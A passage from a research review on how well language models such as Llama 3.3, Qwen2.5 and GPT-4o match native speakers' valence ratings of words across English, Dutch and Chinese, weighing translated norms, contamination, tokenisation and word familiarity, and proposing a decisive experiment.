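This gives 14 per cent for *r* = 0.90 and 18 per cent for *r* = 0.85. Nearly all of these words lie close to the middle of the scale, where a small difference can change the label. Leaving out the 42 per cent of words closest to the English average, as Yuan and colleagues may have done, reduces the share to about 3 per cent for *r* = 0.90 and 6 per cent for *r* = 0.85. Real lists such as ANEW have a larger share of strongly emotional words than a bell curve would, so the true figures are probably lower.

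An English key could therefore lower the score of a model that follows Dutch or Chinese speakers by a few percentage points. It can't explain most of the 43-point gap between Llama's score in English and its score with Dutch questions, or most of Qwen's 75-point gap.

People in one country may rate all words slightly lower than people in another. Huerta-Chavez and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Spaniards rated the ANEW words as less pleasant overall than Americans did. A uniform shift doesn't affect a correlation, but with a fixed cut-off at 5 it causes some mildly pleasant words to be classed as negative.

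### Which words people rate differently

Ratings for some words differ because their translations have other meanings. Huerta-Chavez and colleagues give the example of *pasta*, which is only a food in Mexico but is also slang for money in Spain and Argentina. The English word *table* can be translated as *mesa*, a piece of furniture, or *tabla*, which can mean a board or a table of figures. Other words are translated well but evoke different feelings in each language, as may be true of *vacation* and *hug* in English and Chinese.

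Speakers of the same language disagree about other words. In the English norms of Warriner and colleagues, raters disagreed unusually often about swear words, taboo words and sexual terms, partly because men and women rated them differently. Speed and Brysbaert cite a Polish study in which some people seemed to find words about surprise pleasant and others unpleasant. Raters in the Dutch and English norms also disagreed more about words near the middle of the scale than about very pleasant or very unpleasant ones. A model's apparent mistake on such a word may only mean that its rating matches those of some raters and not others.

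To find out whose ratings a model follows, researchers can subtract the English speakers' rating of each word from both the Dutch speakers' rating and the model's rating of the Dutch word. They then correlate the two lists of differences. For the invented model above, both lists are 0, 0, 2, −2, 2 and −2, so the correlation is 1. If a model copied the English speakers' ratings, its differences would all be zero.

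This method needs two independent sets of English ratings. If both subtractions used the same set, any error in it would enter both lists and make them correlate, even if the model had learned nothing from Dutch speakers. Using ANEW for one subtraction and the norms of Warriner and colleagues for the other avoids this problem, because different people rated the words in each set.

### Norms made by translation

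Most languages have no large set of native ratings, so researchers often translate the English words and keep the English ratings. Buechel and colleagues built on this approach to produce norms for 91 languages, each with at least about 100,000 entries. They started with the nearly 14,000 English words from Warriner and colleagues and got one translation of each from Google's translation service. *Sunshine*, for example, became the German *Sonnenschein* and kept its English valence of 8.1.

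They then trained a small neural network to predict these copied ratings from the German words' embeddings, which were derived from German text. The network gave a new rating to every word with an embedding, so it could rate *Erdbeben* ("earthquake") even though the English equivalent was missing from the starting list. It also replaced the copied rating of *Sonnenschein* with a prediction.

The first step assumes that a word and its translation are equally pleasant, and that one translation per word is enough. The second step partly corrects the resulting errors. If the service chose the wrong sense of an English word, the copied rating may differ from the ratings of similar German words, and the network will tend to predict a rating closer to theirs. On average, the copied valence ratings correlated at 0.80 with native speakers' ratings, and the predicted ones at 0.87.

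Some of the improvement may come from real differences between the languages. If a German word appears in less pleasant contexts than its English translation, its embedding can lower its predicted rating. But the network learned what counts as pleasant only from English ratings, so a difference that affected a whole group of similar words would probably remain.

Buechel and colleagues also compared the predicted norms with pairs of human norms, using only words that appeared in both sets of a pair and not in the network's training data.

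| Language | Shared words | Two human sets with each other | Predicted norms with each human set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 1,032 | 0.95 | 0.94 and 0.92 |
| Chinese | 140 | 0.93 | 0.92 and 0.90 |
| Spanish | 610 | 0.98 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Polish | 445 | 0.94 | 0.84 and 0.85 |
| German | 498 | 0.96 | 0.81 and 0.81 |

The norms derived from English ratings matched Chinese ratings almost as well as a second group of Chinese raters did, although this comparison covered only 140 words. They matched German ratings much less well, even though German is far more closely related to English. Cultural distance can't explain this difference, so the choice of words probably matters a great deal.

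In Spanish, the predicted ratings correlated at 0.91 with native ratings for 612 words from the Spanish version of ANEW, but at only 0.79 for 7,685 words from a much larger list. ANEW contains many strongly emotional words, and correlations are higher when ratings are spread widely. An error of one point lowers the correlation more when most words lie between 4 and 6 than when they range from 1 to 9. The larger list may also include more words that are hard to translate. The gap of 0.12 between the two Spanish lists is as large as many gaps between languages, so a fair comparison of languages needs matching words.

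### Checking the translation or asking native speakers

Researchers can improve translated norms with back-translation. A program translates each word into the other language and back, and the researchers discard the pair if the original word doesn't return. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates of Concreteness, Valence*, did this for ratings of the age at which people learn a word, and kept 18,447 English words that the translation service DeepL turned into German and back without a change.

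Back-translation catches loose or ambiguous translations, but not differences in feeling. The Chinese word for *hug* could translate back to *hug* and still have a lower valence than the English word. The check also removes words without a clear equivalent, and speakers may differ most on those words. Translated norms checked this way could therefore make two languages look more alike than they are.

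Huerta-Chavez and colleagues had three bilingual judges translate the ANEW list separately, a more careful method than machine translation. The judges agreed completely on 75 per cent of the words and reconsidered the rest until they agreed on all of them. The Mexican ratings of these words still correlated less with the American ratings (0.90) than the ratings from two halves of the Mexican group did with each other (0.96). The researchers could find this difference only by collecting ratings from Mexicans.

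*SocioLex-CZ* combines both approaches for 2,999 Czech words. Czech speakers rated the words, and two native speakers with excellent English checked the English equivalents, so researchers can compare Czech and English ratings without replacing one set with the other. Dutch and Chinese also have large sets of ratings by native speakers, so a study of how models judge words in those languages now needs English ratings only to measure how far the models lean towards English speakers.

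### How well models match native speakers

The most direct test of whether models do worse outside English is to ask for ratings in another language and compare them with native speakers' ratings. Conde and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o released in July 2024. They asked the model in German to rate how a person feels when reading a word, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). They repeated the prompt for each word so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

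They also weighted each possible answer by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4, its rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. This separates words that would otherwise all receive a 5.

In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024) used almost the same method in English with GPT-4o. The two studies share several authors, including the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, who also helped create the large English norms.

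| | German study | English study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| Scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 9 |
| Human norms | six sets, 880 to 5,695 words | three sets, 4,083 to 13,914 words |
| Correlation between human sets | above 0.80 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Correlation of model with human sets | above 0.75, mostly above 0.80 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

The GPT models' ratings seem to match people's less closely in German than in English. In English, GPT-4o agreed with each set of human ratings about as well as those sets agreed with one another. In German, GPT-4o-mini's lowest correlations with human ratings were below the lowest correlations between human sets. The difference is not large, and language is only one possible cause.

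The German study used the smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which may have lowered its scores. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested both models on English norms and found that they matched people better than six smaller open models did across all the word properties combined. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini is a capable rater in English, but measuring the effect of German would require its exact valence score on a matching English list.

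The human ratings differ too. One of the six German sets comes from Chinese–German bilinguals, who rated 880 German words. They may feel differently about those words than people who grew up with German, so a model could score lower for agreeing with native speakers. But Buechel and colleagues found that two sets of German ratings correlated at 0.96 on the words they shared, so German speakers can agree very closely, and unreliable raters probably don't explain the whole gap.

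The German prompt also contained a trace of the English norms. Its examples of words that deserve a 7 were *Urlaub* ("vacation"), *fantastisch* and *lachen* ("laugh"), all translated from the English prompt, and *vacation* has the highest valence of all the words in the norms of Warriner and colleagues. Germans may well feel the same about holidays, and three examples are unlikely to change thousands of ratings. But a Chinese prompt with the same examples would tell the model to give the maximum to a word that Chinese speakers rate less highly. Researchers who want to measure a model's own associations should take the examples from native norms or leave them out.

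An older method did about as well as GPT-4o-mini in German. It predicts ratings from word embeddings, using a formula fitted to German speakers' ratings. The test may overstate its accuracy, because some of the ratings used to fit it were also used to test it. In English, GPT-4o matched or beat earlier methods on human ratings that those methods had not been trained on.

Conde and colleagues cite two earlier studies that obtained good estimates of word properties in Spanish. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* describes a model trained further on English speakers' ratings of how familiar words are. Its ratings became gradually worse in Spanish, German and Dutch. That result concerns familiarity rather than valence, but it shows that what a model learns from English raters may not transfer fully to other languages.

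The 637 words that Sianipar and colleagues compared would allow a cleaner test. Americans, Spaniards and Indonesians have rated them, so researchers could ask one model about the words in all three languages and score its answers against each group's ratings. Because the words and the model would stay the same, a lower score in Indonesian would be much easier to interpret. Correcting for the reliability of each set of ratings would remove most of the remaining uncertainty about the raters.

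### Could models have memorised the English norms?

English norms have been on the internet for years and may be in models' training data. A model that had memorised the published rating of *sunshine* could reproduce it without having learned anything about sunshine from other text. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data "contamination". It could create a false advantage for English if English norms appear in the training data more often than German or Indonesian ones, which seems likely because researchers use the English norms so widely.

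Comparing a model's estimates with several sets of norms can indicate whether this happened. Martínez and colleagues included a model that Plisiecki and Sobieszek had deliberately trained on the ratings of Warriner and colleagues. Its valence estimates correlated at 0.97 with those ratings, but at only 0.91 and 0.86 with two other English sets. (Martínez and colleagues give the rank correlation with Warriner's ratings as 0.87, which is so much lower than 0.97 that it may be a misprint.) GPT-4o's estimates correlated at 0.90 with Warriner's ratings and at 0.93 and 0.87 with the other two sets, so they were not especially close to Warriner's.

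If GPT-4o had reproduced Warriner's ratings from memory, its correlation with them would have been close to 1. All three sets of ratings were public before GPT-4o's release, so it could still have memorised some of Warriner's ratings or a mixture of the three sets. The comparison rules out wholesale copying from one source, but partial memorisation could still have raised the English scores by a smaller amount.

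*Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) tested GPT-4 more directly for contamination. One test used ratings of iconicity, which is how much a word's sound or spelling resembles its meaning, as in *slurp*. These ratings appeared only after GPT-4's training, yet the model's answers correlated with them at 0.59, at least as high as the average agreement between one person and the rest. A method for detecting memorised text also gave evidence against contamination. But such methods can miss cases, and the test with new data concerned iconicity, so neither result rules out contamination for valence.

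Trott asked GPT-4 to rate the valence of 379 entries for ambiguous words from norms published in 2019. Each entry specified the meaning, such as *bow* as a ribbon or as part of a ship. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the norms, while GPT-4o's reached 0.92 on a much larger selection from the same norms. This gap is some evidence against memorisation, since models that had memorised the published ratings should also do well on the ambiguous words. The evidence is weak because the two results come from different models and the ambiguous words may cover a narrower range of valence.

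A result about another word property, the age at which people learn a word, suggests the opposite. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on 2,000 human ratings of this age. In Spanish, this raised the correlation between the model's ratings and people's to the level found between groups of people. A similar experiment in English brought little improvement. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* suggests that this difference may arise because models are trained on far more English text, or because their training data already included the English ratings, which would be contamination.

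Defenders of model-generated ratings can reply that models also rate words and phrases that no published norms cover. Martínez and colleagues had GPT-4o rate more than 63,000 multiword English expressions, for which no large set of human valence ratings existed. *I love you*, *summer vacation* and *best friend* were among the ten most pleasant, and *ethnic cleansing* and *child abuse* were among the ten least pleasant. The model can't have copied these ratings from a list, so it must be able to judge valence from what it has learned about the words.

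This reply shows that memory isn't the whole explanation, but not how much it adds. A few sensible examples at the ends of the scale are easy to get right, and nobody can calculate a correlation for the rest without human ratings. Memory can't add much to the score for simple labels. If a model labels 95 per cent of new words correctly and remembers the labels of 40 per cent of the list, its score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.97, only two percentage points higher than without memory. The effect on correlations could be larger, because remembered ratings would also reproduce small differences between words.

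Using newly published norms partly solves this problem. The Mexican ratings appeared in May 2025, so they can't have been in the training data for the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. But that data may have included the older ratings from Spain, which correlate with the Mexican ones at 0.93, so the model could score highly by repeating them. A stricter test would use new ratings, from native speakers of each language, of words missing from earlier norms in both. If the English advantage came from memorised norms, it should disappear on these words.

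## How far training data and familiarity with words explain the gaps

Training could also favour English in a simpler way than through memorised norms. Models are trained on far more English than any other language, so they have more chances to learn how English words are used. Yuan and colleagues point to this difference in training and also suggest that valence depends on "lexical familiarity", or how well the model has learned the word.

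### What each explanation predicts

If how well a model judges a language's words depends on that language's share of the training text, the gaps should be larger for languages with smaller shares. The gaps should also differ between model families, because developers use different mixtures of languages. In a poorly covered language, models should be less accurate on common words as well as rare ones.

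If familiarity with words explains the gaps, models should do badly on rare or oddly spelled words even in English. Whatever the language of the prompt, they should do well on cognates, which are words that look alike and mean the same in two languages, such as the English *problem* and the Dutch *probleem*.

The explanations overlap, because a model that reads little Dutch sees each Dutch word less often. The number of times it has seen a word is roughly

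*n* = *T* × *s* × *f*

where *T* is the total amount of training text, *s* is the language's share of it, and *f* is how often the word occurs in that language. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent are Dutch, and a Dutch word occurs 10 times per million. The model has then seen the word about 150,000 times. If half the text is English, it has seen an English word that occurs once per 50 million tokens equally often.

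If only familiarity matters, the model should judge these two words equally well, even though the Dutch one is common and the English one very rare. If it still judges the Dutch word less accurately, the language's share of the training data must matter in some other way, perhaps because the model understands Dutch instructions less well.

### What Llama and Qwen learned from

Yuan and colleagues write that Llama 3.3 "lacks explicit exposure to Dutch and Chinese". This is almost certainly wrong if it means that the training text contained neither language. Meta's official description of the model, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), lists eight supported languages (English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai) but also states that Meta trained the model on more languages than these. Support means that Meta considers the model suitable for use in a language, which is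 a stricter standard than including the language in training.

According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the first Llama 3 models were trained on multilingual text but intended at the time for use in English. The report also describes a program that sorted web pages into 176 languages before filtering, though this doesn't show how much text in each language survived the filters. Llama 3.1 must have been trained on some Dutch and Mandarin, because Schut and colleagues had it write in both.

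About 8 per cent of the Llama 3 training text is multilingual. An earlier announcement, Meta's *Large Language Model*, put the non-English share at over 5 per cent, across more than 30 languages. It warned that performance in those languages would not match English. Eight per cent of 15 trillion tokens is still 1.2 trillion, or two thirds of the 1.8 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2 in all languages combined. Meta's figure covers all the other languages together, so it doesn't show whether Llama 3 was trained on more Dutch or more Chinese.

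Less is public about Qwen2.5. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that it supports 29 languages, compared with 119 for its successor, Qwen3. The description on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, lists 13 of the 29, including Chinese but not Dutch. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes Qwen2.5 as grounded primarily in Chinese and English. According to *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), Alibaba has not revealed the proportions of the model's training text.

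| | Llama 3 family | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | about 15 trillion tokens | up to 18 trillion tokens |
| Share in languages other than English | about 8% | not published |
| Supported languages | 8 | 29 |
| Chinese | not on the list | on the list |
| Dutch | not on the list | not among the 13 named |

Llama is therefore more English-centred than Qwen, as Yuan and colleagues say. But calling Qwen "multilingual" obscures that it was probably trained on far more Chinese than Dutch, which matters for interpreting its scores.

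### How models split words

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, and rare words usually end up in several pieces. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, explain the most common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts by splitting a sample of text into bytes, the units computers use to store characters. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, merges them into a new token wherever they occur, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

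Suppose the sample contains *hug* ten times, *hut* four times and the Dutch word for "hug", *knuffel*, once. The most frequent pair is *h* and *u*, which occur together 14 times, so the first merge produces *hu*. The most frequent pair is then *hu* and *g*, which occur together ten times, so the second merge produces *hug*. After two merges the English word is a single token, while the Dutch word is still seven separate letters. More Dutch in the sample would have produced more Dutch tokens.

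The script matters too. In the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, but a common Chinese character takes three. If the tokeniser has not merged those bytes, the character becomes three tokens, none of which means anything alone.

Waal and Cassani (2025) show in *Is a cute puyfred cute?* that a space before a word can change how the tokenisers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa split it. With the space, *wonderful* is a single token, while the invented word *brogmub* becomes *bro*, *gm* and *ub*. Without the space, *wonderful* also splits, into *w*, *onder* and *ful*. Because a small change in formatting can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, experiments should present words in the same position and with the same spacing in every language.

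Developers can improve how a tokeniser handles other languages without changing the model's training text much. Meta took 100,000 tokens from an existing tokeniser and added 28,000 to support languages other than English. Hayase and colleagues infer from the order of the merges that 48 per cent of the text used for the added tokens was non-English, compared with about 8 per cent of the model's training text. They also estimate that 39 per cent of the text used for GPT-4o's tokeniser was non-English. GPT-4o still showed an English lead in the Korean experiment, so a multilingual tokeniser doesn't guarantee that a model will match the emotional associations of each language's speakers.

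Several of the pinyin syllables in Yuan and colleagues' examples are also English words, such as *can* in *can ting* ("restaurant"), *you* in *you xian* ("relaxed") and *fan* in *ma fan* ("problem"). The tokeniser may keep each as a single token, but the model has learned them mainly with their English meanings. A low token count therefore does not always mean that the model has learned the Chinese word.

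### Invented words and Singapore English

Invented words are an extreme test of familiarity because no model has seen them before. Waal and Cassani used 1,500 invented English words that people had rated for valence. They represented each word by its embeddings in each model, here the lists of numbers assigned to tokens before any layer processes them. If a word had several tokens, they averaged the embeddings. They fitted a formula to predict the valence of real English words from these numbers, then applied it to the invented words.

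Llama 3.2's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.41 with people's ratings of invented words. A formula that used only the number of times each letter occurred did equally well. Some of the invented words closely resemble real ones, such as *toutured*, which people may have rated as if it were *tortured*. On 309 words without such close neighbours, the formula's correlation was 0.55 and Llama's was only 0.39. Llama did better than the formula on the quarter of words that people rated most negatively, with a correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.19.

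An unfamiliar word therefore still carries some valence, but spelling alone accounts for much of it. This fits the familiarity explanation, since GPT-4o's ratings of real English words correlate with people's at about 0.9. However, the results for real and invented words aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and methods, and invented words have no established meaning.

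Waal and Cassani then placed 51 of the invented words at the end of sentences. In GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and multilingual BERT, the word's predicted valence shifted mainly with the sentence, becoming more positive in pleasant sentences and more negative in unpleasant ones. If context also shapes predictions for unfamiliar real words, changing the prompt should affect rare words more than common ones. The effects of prompt language and familiarity would then be linked, and a study that measured only one could mistake it for the other.

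Some Singapore English words rarely appear in other varieties of English. Siew, Chang and Wong (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, collected ratings for 283 such words and phrases, including *suay* ("unlucky") and *sakar* ("to flatter"). Only 9 of them appear in a large database of North American English words. Ninety students who were native speakers of Singapore English gave the final valence ratings. The researchers also asked GPT-4o for ratings with two versions of the same prompt, one of which described the item as a "Singapore English" word or expression.

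| Prompt | Correlation with people's valence ratings |
|---|---|
| Variety of English not named | 0.42 |
| "Singapore English" named | 0.78 |

Adding two words to the prompt nearly doubled the correlation. GPT-4o must already have contained a good deal of information about these items, but it didn't use that information when the prompt gave no hint of where they came from. A low score on unfamiliar-looking words can therefore result from the model misidentifying the language rather than never having learned the words.

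Even a correlation of 0.78 is lower than GPT-4o's usual results in English. Noise in the human ratings explains little of the gap, because their split-half reliability of 0.92 allows a correlation of up to √0.92 = 0.96. The choice of items may explain more, because most of their ratings lie close to the middle of the scale, and a narrow range lowers correlations.

The result is especially relevant to the pinyin words. Nearly half of the Singapore items come from Hokkien, a Chinese language, and people write them in Latin letters without tone marks. The Dutch questions in Yuan and colleagues' experiment presented words the same way, without saying they were Chinese. Adding "Chinese" before "word" might have raised the scores considerably.

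### Testing familiarity with ordinary words

Invented words and dialect words are unusual, so the familiarity explanation also needs evidence from ordinary vocabulary. Green, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, describe the usual measure, subjective familiarity, as people's own estimate of how familiar they are with a word, typically on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's estimates of familiarity have linear correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 with human ratings. People also tend to learn familiar words early, and the age at which they learn a word correlates at about −0.69 with the logarithm of its frequency.

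Researchers could use existing data to test whether GPT-4o's valence ratings are less accurate for rarer English words. GPT-4o has already rated 126,397 single English words for valence, as Green and colleagues note, and nearly 14,000 English words have human ratings. Researchers could take the words that have both and compare the model's accuracy on common and rare ones.

Such a comparison has two weaknesses. Human ratings of rare words are probably noisier, because fewer raters know the words well, so even a perfect model would match those ratings less closely. Warriner and colleagues also chose mostly well-known words, so their list contains few of the very rare ones on which a model is most likely to fail. Correcting for reliability within each frequency band would address the noise, but covering more rare words requires new ratings.

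### Models with other mixtures of languages

If training share explains the gaps, a model trained on a lot of Chinese should have a smaller gap between Chinese and English, or none. The steering experiments of Laurent and colleagues, which applied the same method to three families of models, offer some evidence for this. The success rate was about 9 points higher in Chinese than in English for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, 8 points lower for Gemma 3 4B and 32 points lower for Llama 3.2 3B, which doesn't officially support Chinese. But success also required the model to write in the right language, so Llama's low score in Chinese may reflect weak writing as well as weak emotional associations. Qwen's advantage in Chinese is also partly due to its low success rate in English, which was less than half of Gemma's.

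A language's share of the training text doesn't explain every result. In the autoencoder study, a classifier sorted Chinese words by emotion at least as well as English ones in Llama 3 8B, although all languages other than English made up only a small part of the model's training text. The absolute amount of text in a language may matter more than its share. Once the training text contains a common word hundreds of thousands of times, further examples may add little.

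A better comparison would use two versions of the same model. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on half a trillion tokens of Korean, scientific and technical text. Researchers could compare it with the original to measure how the extra training changed the valence the model assigns to Korean words. Comparing Llama with Qwen can't isolate this effect, because their developers also used different tokenisers, filters and instructions.

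### Applying both explanations to the Dutch and pinyin conditions

With the monolingual personas in Yuan and colleagues' valence task, both models matched the English labels less often when asked in Dutch about Chinese words written in pinyin than when asked in Chinese about Dutch words. Qwen was trained on more Chinese than Dutch, so if the prompt language's share of the training data matters, Qwen should do better with Chinese questions, which it did. But if the word language's share matters, it should do better on the Chinese words, and it did worse. The training-share explanation makes no clear prediction for Llama, because the shares of Dutch and Chinese in its training data aren't public.

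The familiarity explanation fits both models' results with these personas. People usually write Chinese in characters, so even a model trained on trillions of tokens of Chinese may have encountered few of these words in pinyin without tone marks. The Dutch words appeared in their normal spelling, and many of them look like English. With the bilingual personas, Llama kept the same order, but Qwen matched the labels far more often for the pinyin words than for the Dutch ones. Neither explanation predicts this reversal, because the questions and the words hadn't changed.

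The ten published examples from the monolingual personas fit the familiarity explanation. Four of the Dutch words, *restaurant*, *intellect*, *probleem* and *angst*, look and mean the same or nearly the same in English. When asked in Chinese, Qwen judged all four correctly but only two of the other six. If familiarity made no difference, there would be about a 7 per cent chance that all four lookalikes were among its six correct answers. Yuan and colleagues selected the examples, so this pattern is only a reason to analyse cognates on the full list.

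Their other task gives a stronger hint, because it used the same invented words in every prompt and changed only the language of the prompt and the persona. Llama chose the expected shape, round or spiky, 70.5 per cent of the time in English, 64.8 per cent in Dutch and 60.7 per cent in Chinese. The next table shows how much of its lead over chance Llama lost in each task, assuming chance is 50 per cent.

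| Change from English | Shape task, same words | Valence task, different words |
|---|---|---|
| To Dutch questions | 28% of the lead lost | 87% of the lead lost |
| To Chinese questions | 48% of the lead lost | 25% of the lead lost |

Dutch questions lowered scores far more when they were paired with pinyin words. Qwen did better on the shape task in Dutch (66.2 per cent) than in English (57.9 per cent), so it could follow a Dutch instruction and answer in the required form. A poor grasp of Dutch prompts therefore probably does not explain its very low valence score with the Dutch-only persona.

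The probes show a similar contrast. In the deepest layers of both models, they predicted the shape labels almost perfectly under all five personas. The results of the valence probes differed widely between conditions that used different words. But a probe can learn to predict shape from the letters of an invented word, whereas predicting valence usually requires knowing what a word means, so a change of prompt may affect the two tasks differently.

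These results suggest that the pinyin words caused much of Llama's low valence score with Dutch questions, but they can't show how much, because the language of the question and the language of the word always changed together. The persona also complicates the interpretation, because a model told that it speaks only Dutch may be following instructions when it fails to recognise a Chinese word, even if the word is familiar and its training included plenty of Chinese.

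### An experiment that could decide

To separate these causes, an experiment would need to vary each one while holding the others constant. It could use 600 concepts, each presented in five forms: English, Dutch, Chinese characters, pinyin with tone marks and pinyin without them. Each form would appear in English, Dutch and Chinese prompts, with either no persona or the persona of a native English, Dutch or Mandarin speaker. Each model would then give a modest 600 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 36,000 short replies.

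Researchers should score the models' answers about Dutch and Chinese words against native speakers' ratings. One Dutch set of ratings cited by Mendes and Martins covers 4,300 words and gives the age at which people learn them, which would help match words for familiarity.

Pleasant and unpleasant words also need to be matched for frequency. Siew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between frequency and valence among 135 of the Singapore English words, so frequent words tended to be more pleasant. If the pleasant words on a list are also the familiar ones, a model that answers "negative" whenever it doesn't recognise a word will appear better at judging valence than it is.

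The formula for exposure suggests a way to analyse the results. For each word, researchers would predict the log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds = *a* + *b* × log *f* + *c* × log *s*

Here *f* is again the word's frequency within its language and *s* is the language's share of the training text. Halving either one halves the number of times the model has seen the word, so *b* and *c* should be equal if only exposure matters. If only the language's share matters, *b* should be zero. If exposure matters and the language's share has an additional effect, *c* should be larger than *b*. Fitting this equation requires models whose developers publish each language's share of the training text.

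The next table gives simpler predictions that don't require exact shares. It treats each explanation as if it alone were true, although both may be partly right.

| Comparison | If training share decides | If familiarity decides |
|---|---|---|
| Common and rare English words | similar accuracy | rare words do worse |
| Chinese characters and pinyin without tones | similar accuracy | pinyin does worse, even in Qwen |
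| Dutch cognates and other Dutch words of equal frequency | similar accuracy | cognates do better in every prompt language |
| Common Dutch and Chinese words in Llama and Qwen | gaps follow each model's training mixture | small gaps in both models |
| Korean words before and after extra Korean training | common and rare words both improve | mainly rare words improve |

Removing the Dutch-only persona while keeping the question in Dutch would test whether role-play lowered the scores for pinyin. If the scores rose, role-play caused part of the original gap. Adding the word's language to the prompt, as Siew and colleagues did, would test whether the model had failed to recognise the pinyin as Chinese. If the scores then approached those for Chinese characters, the gap came mostly from that failure, rather than from unfamiliarity with the words.
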